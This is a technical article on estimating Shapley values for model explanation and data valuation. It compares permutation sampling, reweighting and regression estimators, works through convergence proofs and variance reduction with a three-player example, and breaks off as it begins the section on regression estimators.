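# Evaluating Shapley-value estimators: proofs of convergence and the choice of reference values

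## What is estimated and what counts as error

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a jointly earned sum among the people who earned it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain models by treating a model's inputs as players in a game and its output as the sum to divide. They read each input's Shapley value as its share of the credit. The players can also be training examples, in which case the sum is usually the trained model's accuracy.

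Computing Shapley values exactly takes one evaluation of the model for every subset of the players, and each extra player doubles the number of subsets, so most users estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, counted 24 distinct algorithms for input features alone, and more have appeared since. Choosing among them means comparing their errors, which requires first deciding which reference values to measure the errors against.

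### Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

N is the set of all n players. A coalition S is any subset of N, including the empty set ∅ and N itself. The game is a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition. When the players are the input features for one prediction, v(S) is the model's output with only the features in S present. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so v also depends on a masking rule that replaces the missing values, for instance with averages.

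For a three-player game small enough to work by hand, let v(S) be the sum of 4 if S contains player 1, 6 if it contains players 1 and 2, and 3 if it contains all three. Then v({1}) = 4, v({1,2}) = 10, v({1,3}) = 4 and v({1,2,3}) = 13. The other four coalitions lack player 1 and have value 0.

What is player 2 worth here? The natural measure is the marginal contribution, the amount by which the value rises when the player joins, but this depends on who is already there. Player 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition, 6 to {1} and 9 to {1,3}. Shapley's rule lets the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and takes the average. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, phrase this as an expected value: if all n! joining orders are equally likely, a player's Shapley value is its expected marginal contribution.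 In symbols, the permutation form is

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where the sum runs over all orders π, and P is the set of players who come before i in π. Three players have six orders:

| Joining order | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
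| 3, 2, 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The Shapley values are therefore (8, 4, 1). Every row adds up to 13, the value of the full coalition, so the averages do too. Game theorists call this property efficiency. This game also has a shortcut. Player 1 earns the 4 alone, players 1 and 2 split the 6 equally, and all three split the 3 equally, which again gives values of 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, 3 + 1 = 4, and 1.

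The table contains some repetition. In the orders 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2, player 2 joins the same coalition {1,3} and so adds the same 9. Grouping the orders by the coalition that player i joins turns the average into the subset form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that the members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Player 2 gets (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·6 + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·9 = 4, as before.

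The subset form also shows why exact computation needs 2^n evaluations. Every coalition's value enters every player's formula, with a positive weight if the player belongs to the coalition and a negative weight if not. Changing any one value therefore changes all n Shapley values, so an algorithm with no information about v beyond the values it has looked up must evaluate every coalition. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) gives a tenth of a second as an example time for one forward pass of a model. At that rate, evaluating all 1,048,576 coalitions of twenty players takes about 29 hours, and thirty players take 3.4 years. Some games, such as those that come from decision trees, have enough known structure to allow a faster exact calculation, but most don't.

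### Three ways to estimate it

As Rundel and colleagues describe, nearly all estimators first evaluate v on some of the coalitions, then turn those values into estimates. An estimator's budget is the number of coalitions it may evaluate. Older papers often defined it as the number of marginal contributions instead. In *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023), Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues argue for counting evaluations of v, because these take up most of the running time and some estimators never compute a marginal contribution.

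Permutation sampling follows the table above but uses a random selection of rows. It draws m joining orders, records what each player adds in each order, and averages each player's contributions. Mann and Shapley applied Monte Carlo sampling to electoral college voting in 1960, and Castro and colleagues extended the approach to cooperative games in general in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). One order requires n + 1 evaluations because the algorithm starts from v(∅) and adds the players one by one, reusing the value after each player joins as the value before the next one joins. In the three-player game, the order 2, 1, 3 takes four evaluations and yields one contribution for each player, (10, 0, 3).

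Reweighting avoids computing marginal contributions. Multiplying out the subset form gives a weighted average of the values of coalitions that include player i, minus a weighted average of the values of those that don't. For player 2 these averages are 6 and 2, so the difference is 4. An estimator can therefore draw single coalitions and multiply each value by its coefficient in the formula, divided by the probability of drawing that coalition. Each evaluation then contributes to the estimates for all n players, but the variance tends to be higher. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, point out that the variance of averaged marginal contributions depends on the squared differences [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]², whereas the variance of the reweighted estimator depends on the squared values v(S)², which are generally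 much larger. For example, adding 100 to every coalition value leaves the marginal contributions unchanged, but the reweighted terms become much larger and have to cancel.

Regression can also give the Shapley values. It fits an additive function, β₀ plus a coefficient βᵢ for each player present, to the coalition values by weighted least squares. The fit must match v(∅) and v(N) exactly, and every other coalition S gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], where C(n,|S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. When all coalitions are included, the coefficients βᵢ are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, solves the same problem on a sample of coalitions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives the derivation.

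The fit can be poor and still give the exact Shapley values. In the three-player game, the six coalitions between ∅ and N all have equal weight, and the best fit has the correct coefficients, (8, 4, 1), although it misses the six coalition values by 4, 4, 1, 2, 5 and 5. But when the fit is poor, the answer depends on which coalitions are sampled. Fitting only to {1}, {2} and {3} gives (7, 3, 3), while fitting only to the three pairs gives (9, 5, −1). If the game were additive, either sample would give the exact answer.

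The method also works with surrogates that are not additive. A surrogate can be any simpler function fitted to the sampled values, provided that its own Shapley values are easy to compute. Researchers have used polynomials, tree ensembles and, in *ShaplEIG* (2026), a Gaussian process, which also measures uncertainty and so helps to choose the next coalition. A surrogate f will usually differ from v somewhere, and Witter and colleagues correct for that. The Shapley values of a sum of games are the sums of the games' Shapley values, so φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f). They compute the first part exactly and estimate the second by reweighting. The variance now depends on [v(S) − f(S)]², so it shrinks as the surrogate improves.

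Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that a broad class of reweighting and regression estimators has, to leading order, the same error as an estimator that combines a surrogate for v with a reweighted correction. The surrogate is zero everywhere in plain reweighting, and in regression the fitting procedure supplies it implicitly. Accuracy at a given budget therefore depends on how the estimator draws its coalitions and how closely the surrogate follows v.

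### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimate from random coalitions is itself random, so two runs give two answers. Its bias is the gap between its average over many runs and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between a run and that average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, combines them:

E‖φ̂ − φ‖² = E‖φ̂ − E[φ̂]‖² + ‖E[φ̂] − φ‖²

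Here φ is the list of true Shapley values, φ̂ is the list of estimates, E is the average over runs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over the players. The first term on the right is the variance, and the second is the squared bias.

Permutation sampling has no bias, because each random order is a fair draw from the population whose average is φ. All of its error is variance, which the table of six orders is enough to calculate. Player 1 adds 4, 4, 10, 13, 4 or 13, around an average of 8. The squared deviations are 16, 16, 4, 25, 16 and 25, and their mean is 17. The same calculation gives 17 for player 2 and 2 for player 3. Averaging m independent draws divides the variance by m, so the expected total squared error after m permutations is

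(17 + 17 + 2)/m = 36/m

The three contributions within one order always sum to 13, so they are not independent. This doesn't matter here, because the total squared error is the sum of the players' squared errors.

After 100 permutations, the expected squared error is 0.36, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.6 from (8, 4, 1). After 400 permutations, that distance is half as large. Comparing games of different scale requires a relative error. Witter and colleagues, for example, divide the squared error by the squared length of the true vector, which is 64 + 16 + 1 = 81 in this game. The normalised expected squared error after 100 permutations is therefore 0.36/81, or about 0.0044.

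The same game can put a number on the cost of reweighting. A budget of T evaluations pays for T/4 permutations, which gives an expected squared error of 144/T. Drawing single coalitions uniformly from the eight and reweighting them gives about 546/T, nearly four times as much. Uniform drawing is a crude choice and better schemes exist, so the ratio says little about reweighting in general. The accounting matters too. If permutation sampling stores v(∅) and v(N) instead of evaluating them afresh for every order, each permutation needs only two further evaluations and the error falls to roughly 72/T. (With eight coalitions in total, of course, nobody would sample in the first place.)

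Some estimators accept bias to reduce computation or variance. Truncated permutation sampling is popular for crediting training data, where each evaluation can mean training a model. It stops partway through an order once performance has levelled off and counts the remaining players' contributions as zero. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that the stopping threshold limits the resulting bias.

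Covert and Lee could not establish whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, because its solution multiplies two random quantities that depend on the same sample. They built a provably unbiased variant and ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset. Variance made up almost all of the error in both, and the original had much lower variance, so they recommend the original. The "true" values they used to measure error were themselves estimates from a long sampling run, a common practice that is open to dispute.

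Authors use "consistency" in two senses. For Covert and Lee, a consistent estimator converges to the true values as the number of samples grows without limit. In *ShaplEIG*, it reaches them once it has evaluated all 2^n coalitions. The two senses differ in the three-player game, where six permutations drawn at random with replacement leave an expected squared error of 36/6 = 6, while using each of the six possible permutations once leaves none. A consistent estimator can still be biased. The method of Witter and colleagues is consistent but biased if it fits and corrects the surrogate on the same coalitions, and it becomes unbiased if it uses separate ones. A method that only reports the Shapley values of a fitted surrogate may be neither consistent nor unbiased.

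Mean squared error averages the squared error over possible runs of the estimator. A user who runs it only once may care more about the chance of a large error, so Kolpaczki and colleagues also consider the probability that an estimate misses the true value by more than a tolerance ε. Sample-complexity results give a budget that keeps this probability below a chosen δ for a stated class of games.

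### Errors that more sampling does not remove

Everything so far takes v as given, as do most convergence proofs. *MeClear* (2026), which assigns credit to the stored memories of an AI agent, explicitly holds the measured game fixed and bounds only the error from sampling permutations. Estimators are designed to reduce this sampling error, which can be tiny even when the game itself is wrong.

The value function v is often an approximation, and its errors carry over to the Shapley values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a method for deciding which sentences to keep in a language model's input, replaces the true value function with a trained network and bounds the total error by two terms. The sampling term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of permutations. The other stays at 2ε, where ε is the network's largest error on any coalition, because a marginal contribution is the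 difference between two values that can each be off by ε. If every value in the three-player game could be off by 0.5, each Shapley value could be off by 1, however many permutations were sampled.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) considers random noise that is independent from one evaluation to the next, with variance σ². This noise adds 2σ² to the variance of each marginal contribution, which would raise the three-player error from 36/m to (36 + 6σ²)/m. The error still goes to zero as m grows, provided that each evaluation has new noise. If a program stores noisy coalition values and reuses them, the estimates converge to the Shapley values of the stored, noisy game.

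Sometimes there is no single game whose Shapley values an estimate should match. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, describe hospitals that each supply a fresh random batch of 500 patient records per query, so every query defines a new game with its own Shapley values. In their worked example, the estimate for player 3 is 4.5 in one game and 2.5 in another. Some of this gap may be estimation error rather than variation between batches, because each estimate averages only two permutations, and in the first game those two gave 4 and 5. Jia and Pei note that the measured variance across games includes this permutation error unless each game's values are exact.

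The word "bias" can be confusing because it is used in two ways. Chen and colleagues call a method biased if it only approximates the intended game, even if its sampling adds no systematic error. In a convergence proof, the same method would count as unbiased, because error is measured from the Shapley values of the game the method actually uses. Both usages are reasonable, but a claim that an estimator is unbiased means little unless the reader knows which game it refers to.

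Estimation error does not measure how well Shapley values explain a model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the value function. Even when everyone agrees on the game, its Shapley values leave out some of how it behaves. In a second three-player game, player 1 always adds 8, player 2 always adds 4 and player 3 always adds 1, whoever else is present. Its Shapley values are (8, 4, 1), the same as in the original game. A single permutation finds them exactly because the contributions never vary, whereas in the original game the error is 36/m. Player 2 alone is worth 4 in the second game and nothing in the original. Shapley values cannot show this difference, however accurately they are estimated, but interaction indices, which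 score players jointly, recover some of it.

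## How convergence is proved for sampling averages

The error of 36/m in the three-player game was calculated by listing all six joining orders. Listing every order is infeasible in a game large enough to need sampling. A convergence proof needs only a general fact about the game, such as a limit on how much a player can add, to derive a budget that is large enough for every game with that property.

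Most proofs for sampling estimators take the same four steps:

1. Write the estimate as an average of independent random terms whose expected value is the Shapley value.
2. Bound the variance of these terms, or their range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest possible value.
3. Apply a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how often such an average lands far from its expected value.
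4. Extend the result from one player to all of them.

### A guarantee for one player

Permutation sampling satisfies the first step by design, because its terms are a player's marginal contributions in m independent random orders. For the third step, Castro and colleagues relied in 2009 on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent terms is approximately normally distributed. If the player's marginal contributions have variance σ², the estimate lies within ε of the Shapley value with probability of about 1 − δ once

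m ≥ z²σ²/ε²

where z comes from the normal distribution and equals 1.96 for δ = 0.05.

As Maleki and colleagues point out, the confidence interval is only approximate. The normal approximation becomes exact only as m grows without limit, and its error at a finite m depends on an unknown distribution. Suppose a player adds 1 in one order out of a thousand and nothing in the others. A sample of 100 permutations then has a 90% chance of giving only zeros. In that case the estimated variance is also zero, so the confidence interval has no width and misses the true value of 0.001.

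Maleki and colleagues use two inequalities that hold at every m. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the variance:

P(|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(mε²), so m ≥ σ²/(δε²) is enough.

Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range r of the marginal contributions:

P(|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²/r²), so m ≥ r²/(2ε²) · ln(2/δ) is enough.

In the three-player game, player 1's contributions have variance 17 and range 9, and player 3's have variance 2 and range 3. For an error below 1 with 95% probability, the three formulas give these numbers of permutations:

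| Theorem | Must know | Player 1 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem (approximate) | Variance | 66 | 8 |
| Chebyshev | Variance | 340 | 40 |
| Hoeffding | Range | 150 | 17 |

The number of permutations required grows with 1/δ under Chebyshev's inequality but only with ln(1/δ) under Hoeffding's. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number required for player 1 to 17,000 under Chebyshev's and 308 under Hoeffding's. The range is also easier to know in advance than the variance. If v is a probability, for example, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1.

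Maleki and colleagues add a bound for players whose Shapley value is small compared with the range r, in which the error after m samples scales as √(r/m). They present this as a trade-off against a Hoeffding error of order r/m, but the Hoeffding formula gives r/√m, so both bounds shrink at the same rate as m grows. The new bound's constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to choose the number of samples.

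### A guarantee for all players

A single random order supplies one marginal contribution for every player, so the same m permutations can serve all n of them. The contributions within an order depend on one another, but the union bound works anyway: the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Allowing each player a failure probability of δ/n gives

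m ≥ r²/(2ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

For n = 20, r = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(800) ≈ 6.68, and the formula gives about 33,400 permutations. At roughly 20 evaluations each, that is 668,000 evaluations, while the exact calculation takes 1,048,576. Sampling enough permutations to meet the guarantee therefore saves only about a third of the evaluations, and at ε = 0.008 it saves almost none.

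Setting r = 1 also favors sampling. It fits a game with values between 0 and 1 in which no player ever lowers the value. If players can lower it, r is 2, the required number of permutations quadruples to about 134,000, and enumeration takes fewer evaluations than sampling. Sampling compares far better in larger games, because the required number of permutations grows only logarithmically with n. With r = 1, forty players need about 36,900 permutations, or 1.5 million evaluations, while an exact calculation needs 1.1 trillion.

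Hoeffding's bound was pessimistic when Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues tested it in *Approximating power indices* (2009). They simulated weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, where a coalition has value 1 if its members' votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise, and ran the estimator 10,000 times on each game. In one ten-player game, the bound allowed one estimate in 40 to miss by more than 0.025, but only about one in 100,000 did. In twelve-player games, 19% to 25% of the permutations the bound prescribed were enough to meet the target.

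The variance explains most of this slack. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 0.25, which occurs when a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one in half of all orders. The values of the twelve players sum to 1, so the average player does this in one order out of twelve, with a variance of 0.076. Putting that variance into the central limit formula at δ = 0.025 gives a sample size about 18% of what Hoeffding's inequality requires, close to what Bachrach and colleagues measured.

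All of these bounds limit the error of each player separately. Many papers instead measure the length of the whole error vector, ‖φ̂ − φ‖, whose square is the total squared error. If each of n errors is at most ε, the vector can still be as long as ε√n, so the 33,400 permutations above guarantee only that the vector error is at most 0.045. To guarantee 0.01 from these bounds, each player's error must be at most 0.01/√20, which takes 20 times as many permutations: 668,000, or 13.4 million evaluations.

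*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rates for permutation sampling, which needs on the order of n log n evaluations for a fixed error per player and n² log n for a fixed error of the whole vector. Two papers can therefore report very different sample complexities for the same algorithm, depending on which error they bound.

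### Using each evaluation for every player

Permutation sampling uses about n evaluations to give each player one new term. A method that updated every player after every evaluation could remove that factor of n. Jia and colleagues borrowed an idea from group testing, in which laboratories pool samples to reduce the number of tests. The value of a random coalition that contains player i but not player j helps estimate the difference φᵢ − φⱼ, so each evaluation informs the estimates for many pairs. Their algorithm estimates all the pairwise differences, then looks for n values that match them and add up to v(N). For a fixed vector error, it needs on the order of n(log n)² evaluations, compared with n² log n for permutation sampling.

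Kolpaczki and colleagues' method, SVARM, does this without pairs. It separately estimates the two weighted averages used in reweighting, φᵢ⁺ for coalitions with player i and φᵢ⁻ for those without, by alternating between two ways of drawing a coalition. The first draws S with probability 1/(|S| · C(n,|S|) · Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and updates every member's φ⁺ average with v(S). The second replaces |S| with n − |S| and updates every non-member's φ⁻ average. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that no other pair of distributions gives every player correctly weighted samples.

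For a total budget of T evaluations, of which 2n go to a warm-up phase, the variance of one player's estimate is at most

2Hₙ(σᵢ⁺² + σᵢ⁻²)/(T − 2n)

where σᵢ⁺² and σᵢ⁻² are the variances of the coalition values with and without the player. Permutation sampling has a variance of about nσ²/T. SVARM therefore replaces n with 2Hₙ, which grows only logarithmically, but it also replaces the variance of marginal contributions with that of coalition values. For n = 100, 2Hₙ is about 10.4, so SVARM has the smaller bound if σᵢ⁺² + σᵢ⁻² is less than about 9.6 times σ². For player 3 in the three-player game the two variances are 34 and 20, while the marginal contributions have a variance of 2. With so few players, reuse can't make up for a ratio of 27.

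### Bounding the whole vector at once

The one-for-all estimator (OFA), which Weida Li and Yaoliang Yu introduced in 2024, also uses every evaluation for every player. For each player and coalition size, it keeps separate averages for coalitions with and without the player, then combines them at the end. The same sample can therefore estimate the Shapley value or any other semi-value, an average that weights coalition sizes differently. OFA needs on the order of (n/ε²)·log(n/δ) evaluations for a vector error of ε, and its memory use grows with n².

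Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, trace the log n in this bound to the union bound. The proof forces every player's error below ε/√n simultaneously, although the length of the vector depends only on the sum of the squares. They use an inequality for vectors instead, which they adapt from a 1995 book by Yurinsky. If T independent random vectors have mean zero and an expected squared length of at most σ², then

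P(‖average‖ ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−Tε²/(4σ²))

for every ε below a limit that rarely matters here. The number of players can enter only through σ².

Their basic estimator draws a coalition size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability q_s, then a coalition S uniformly from those of that size. After T draws it computes

φ̂ᵢ = (v(N) − v(∅))/n + (1/T) · Σₜ v(Sₜ)·zᵢ(Sₜ)

where zᵢ(S) is 1/(s·q_s) if player i belongs to S and −1/((n − s)·q_s) if not. This is the reweighting estimator with the empty and full coalitions taken out and computed exactly. It stores only a few numbers per player, so its memory grows with n instead of n².

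The size distribution is still free, and the proof shows how to choose it. The vector z(S) has an average squared length of n·D(q), where

D(q) = Σₛ 1/(s(n − s)·q_s)

If no coalition value exceeds C in absolute terms, the expected squared length of a term is at most nD(q)C². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D(q) is smallest when q_s is proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), a distribution that favours very small and very large coalitions. OFA already used it. With this choice z(S) has the same length for every coalition, and D(q) reaches its minimum D*, which stays below π² ≈ 9.9 however many players there are. The guarantee becomes

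T ≥ (4nD*C²/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

which is of order (n/ε²)·log(1/δ).

Li and colleagues apply the same inequality to two older size distributions, both from unbiased versions of KernelSHAP. The original version draws sizes in proportion to 1/(s(n − s)), and leverage score sampling draws them uniformly. Their budgets are (8C²n·ln n/ε²)·ln(2/δ) for the original and (72C²n·ln n/ε²)·ln(2/δ) for leverage score sampling. (Both take ln n as an upper limit for Hₙ₋₁, which is in fact slightly larger.)

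The ninefold difference between these constants has nothing to do with the size distributions, for which D(q) is identical. Leverage score sampling also subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size from each value, and the proof allows the adjusted value to be as large as 3C, which becomes a factor of 9 when squared. On a real game the subtraction may well make the values smaller. Comparing D(q) directly gives a better idea of how much the optimal distribution helps:

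| Players | D(q), optimal sizes | D(q), either older distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 15.0 |

The gain is 8% for twenty players and 38% for a thousand, so the asymptotic improvement can matter little for a table with twenty columns.

The constants also matter when comparing with permutation sampling. In the twenty-player game with values between 0 and 1, subtracting 1/2 from every value leaves the Shapley values unchanged and allows C = 1/2. Li and colleagues' formula then guarantees a vector error of 0.045 with about 228,000 evaluations, compared with 668,000 for permutation sampling. However, permutation sampling guarantees an error below 0.01 for every player, while under a vector bound the whole error of 0.045 could fall on one player. For a vector error of 0.01, even the new formula gives 4.6 million evaluations, more than four times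 as many as enumeration needs.

### Reducing the variance

The recipe takes the variance of the terms as it finds it. Several methods reduce that variance without adding evaluations.

A control variate is a second quantity, computed from the same random draws, whose true value is known. If the sample overestimates the known quantity, it probably overestimates the unknown one too, so the method subtracts a multiple of the known error. With the best multiple, the estimate's variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. Halving the variance requires a correlation of 0.71, and removing 90% requires 0.95. The surrogates of Witter and colleagues work on the same principle.

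Adalina, the adaptive algorithm that gives Li and colleagues' paper its name, uses the simplest control variate there is, a constant. All players have Shapley value zero in a constant game, so v(S) − γ can replace v(S) for any γ. The mean squared error of the basic estimator is

(nD*·E[v(S)²] − ‖φ′‖²)/T

where φ′ is the vector of Shapley values after subtracting (v(N) − v(∅))/n from each. Replacing v with v − γ changes only the first term, which is smallest when γ is the average sampled value. Adalina estimates this average as it goes. That introduces a small bias, but the added error shrinks with 1/T².

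The three-player game shows how much such choices matter. Uniform draws from all eight coalitions gave an expected squared error of about 546/T. The basic estimator of Li and colleagues gives 107/T. Subtracting the average value, 3, lowers the error to 53/T, below the 72/T of permutation sampling with stored end values. Li and colleagues also prove that, for the Shapley value, any function of coalition size can replace the constant. Subtracting the average value at each size gives 37/T.

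A better approximation of the model, if one is available, can reduce the variance further. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, replace the model with its Taylor expansion around the input, a linear or quadratic function whose Shapley values have a formula. They tested this on five datasets, with 40 inputs from each and 50 repeated estimates per input. For logistic regression on German credit data, the variance for the most important features fell by 83% to 94%. For random forests, which are step functions and hard to approximate smoothly, it fell by only 2% to 7% on census data. In one neural network setting it rose by 1%. Users can estimate the correlation from the same run to see roughly how much the correction helps in their own case.

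Stratification divides the marginal contributions into groups, usually by coalition size, and samples each group separately, so that differences between groups no longer add to the error. In the three-player game, player 1 adds 4 to the empty coalition, 10 or 4 to a coalition of one, and 13 to the coalition of two, so contributions vary only within the middle group. Splitting m samples equally among the three sizes gives this player's estimate a variance of 3/m, compared with 17/m without stratification.

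Proving that stratification helps is harder. Maleki and colleagues study games in which every coalition's value per member lies between a and b. The range of contributions to coalitions of size k is then at most d(k + 1), where d = 2(b − a). They apply Hoeffding's inequality to each coalition size, add up the error bounds, and minimise the sum by making the number of samples for size k proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3).

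Their final formula gives an error proportional to d(n + 1)/(2√m), but the last step of the derivation wrongly replaces (Σ(k + 1)^(2/3))^(3/2) with Σ(k + 1), which is smaller. With two sizes, for example, it uses 3 instead of 4.2. The formula therefore omits a factor of up to √n. With that factor restored, the stratified bound for twenty players and δ = 0.05 is roughly three times the plain Hoeffding bound.

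The problem comes from the proof rather than from stratification, because adding up n worst-case errors ignores the cancellation between errors of opposite sign. Hoeffding's inequality also covers terms with different ranges, so applying it once to all the samples together avoids the problem. If the number of samples at each size is proportional to the range at that size, the average range, d(n + 1)/2, replaces the largest, about dn, which roughly halves the plain Hoeffding error bound.

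In the stratified version of SVARM, Kolpaczki and colleagues compute the averages for the smallest and largest coalition sizes exactly, which takes 2n + 1 evaluations, and use each remaining evaluation to update one group average for each player. Their Hoeffding bound for this version depends less favourably on n than the bound for plain SVARM, but plain SVARM rarely performed as well in experiments with three synthetic games and three 14-player explanation tasks. Coalitions of the same size tend to have similar values, so stratifying lowers the variance, but the asymptotic notation hides this reduction.

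The joining orders don't have to be independent either. For example, each random order can be followed by its reverse. A player who joined early then joins late, and the errors in the two contributions often have opposite signs. In the three-player game, the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse average to (8.5, 3, 1.5), with a squared distance of 1.5 from (8, 4, 1). The other two pairs have the same squared distance. After m orders drawn in random pairs, the expected squared error is 3/m, compared with 36/m for independent orders.

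Mitchell and colleagues go further and choose a whole set of permutations that is evenly spread, which is called quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. According to Kolpaczki and colleagues' summary, one technique uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between permutations, to minimise the discrepancy between the chosen set and the full population, and the other uses a geometric link between points on a sphere and permutations. Such sets can represent the population better than random draws, but the permutations in them are not independent, so the basic recipe doesn't apply.

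### Why a better bound can mean a worse estimate

A guarantee for every game has to cover the worst case, which for Li and colleagues' estimator is typically a game in which every coalition has the value C or −C. Real models rarely produce such values. If all the values lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the worst-case formula with C = 0.8 uses a squared value of 0.64, but their variance around the average is at most 0.01.

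Proofs also penalise useful dependence between samples. Adalina has a lower mean squared error than the basic estimator, up to a term that vanishes with 1/T², unless the average sampled value happens to be zero. Its guaranteed budget is nevertheless larger by a factor of more than nine:

T ≥ (36nD*C²/ε²) · ln(4/δ)

The running average makes the terms depend on each other, so the proof bounds the error of the running average separately and adds it to the remaining error. Pairing each permutation with its reverse also makes terms dependent. Each pair counts as a single independent term, so Hoeffding's formula with the same r requires twice as many permutations, although the actual error in the three-player game is twelve times smaller.

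The assumed class of games can also change a ranking. Li and colleagues discuss a game from a 2025 paper by Chen, Seshadri and co-authors in which the optimal size distribution does worse than leverage score sampling by a factor of √n. The values in that game grow in proportion to n, but the optimality result assumes they stay within a fixed limit C. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on whether the user's value function is bounded, such as a probability, or grows with the number of players, as a sum can.

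Settling such cases requires measured errors. Li and colleagues compared estimators on tree models from twelve datasets, with 32 to 3,072 features as players, and computed exact reference values from the trees. Most estimates used 1,000 evaluations per player, but those for the three largest datasets used 100 or 20. Adalina did consistently well for the other semi-values, but for the Shapley value, unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate. The version of KernelSHAP they tested draws coalition sizes from the same optimal distribution as Adalina and has a guarantee of the same order, but it subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size, whereas Adalina subtracts a constant. In the three-player game, subtracting the best constant gives a smaller error (53/T) than subtracting the standard multiple (112/T).

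### How much room is left

Li and colleagues' size distribution is optimal only for their bound and their form of estimator. A lower bound is a stronger result because it sets a number of evaluations below which no estimator can succeed on every game.

Guarantees limit the absolute error, or the error relative to some overall quantity, because it is infeasible to guarantee estimates that are correct to within a constant factor for every player. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), by Musco and Witter, considers such estimates. If v is zero everywhere, so are the Shapley values. If v is nonzero for a single coalition, its members have nonzero Shapley values. To tell these cases apart, an estimator that can only look up values of v has to find that one coalition among 2ⁿ.

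For absolute error, the clearest lower bounds concern the Banzhaf value, the semi-value that gives equal weight to every coalition a player can join. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), by Wang and Jia, compares games in which one player never adds anything with games in which that player adds 1 to a fraction 2ε of the coalitions. An estimator with error below ε must tell these games apart, so it must sample at least one of the coalitions to which the player adds 1. That requires at least (1 − 2δ)/(2ε) samples, or 45 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,400 samples are sufficient for one player with range 1.

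Most of that gap comes from the choice of example. Suppose instead that the player's contribution to each coalition is a coin toss, equal to 1 with probability 1/2 + ε in one family of games and 1/2 − ε in the other. Telling two such coins apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. When there are far more coalitions than that, any estimator of the Banzhaf value needs at least on the order of 1/ε² samples in the worst case.

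Bachrach and colleagues show that estimating the Banzhaf value efficiently requires randomness. Any deterministic algorithm with an error below a constant times 1/√n needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n evaluations for some game, whereas random sampling reaches the same accuracy with a number of evaluations proportional to n. They also prove that no randomised algorithm using a polynomial number of evaluations can make the error shrink faster than every polynomial in n.

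For regression, *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) cites a known lower bound, which implies that its own guarantee can be improved only by a factor of log n. This lower bound concerns how well a sampled regression fits the game, so it doesn't rule out a better estimator that doesn't use regression. None of these lower bounds settles whether the factor n in the (n/ε²)·log(1/δ) bound is necessary for estimating the whole vector of Shapley values.

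## How convergence is proved for regression estimators

Regression estimators also evaluate random coalitions, but their output solves an equation with random quantities on both sides and is not an average of independent terms. The four-step proof for sampling averages therefore doesn't apply. KernelSHAP, a regression estimator published in 2017, had no guarantee for a finite number of evaluations until 2025.

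### The full problem and the sampled problem

The Shapley values are the coefficients β₁, …, βₙ that minimise

Σ_S w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} βᵢ]²

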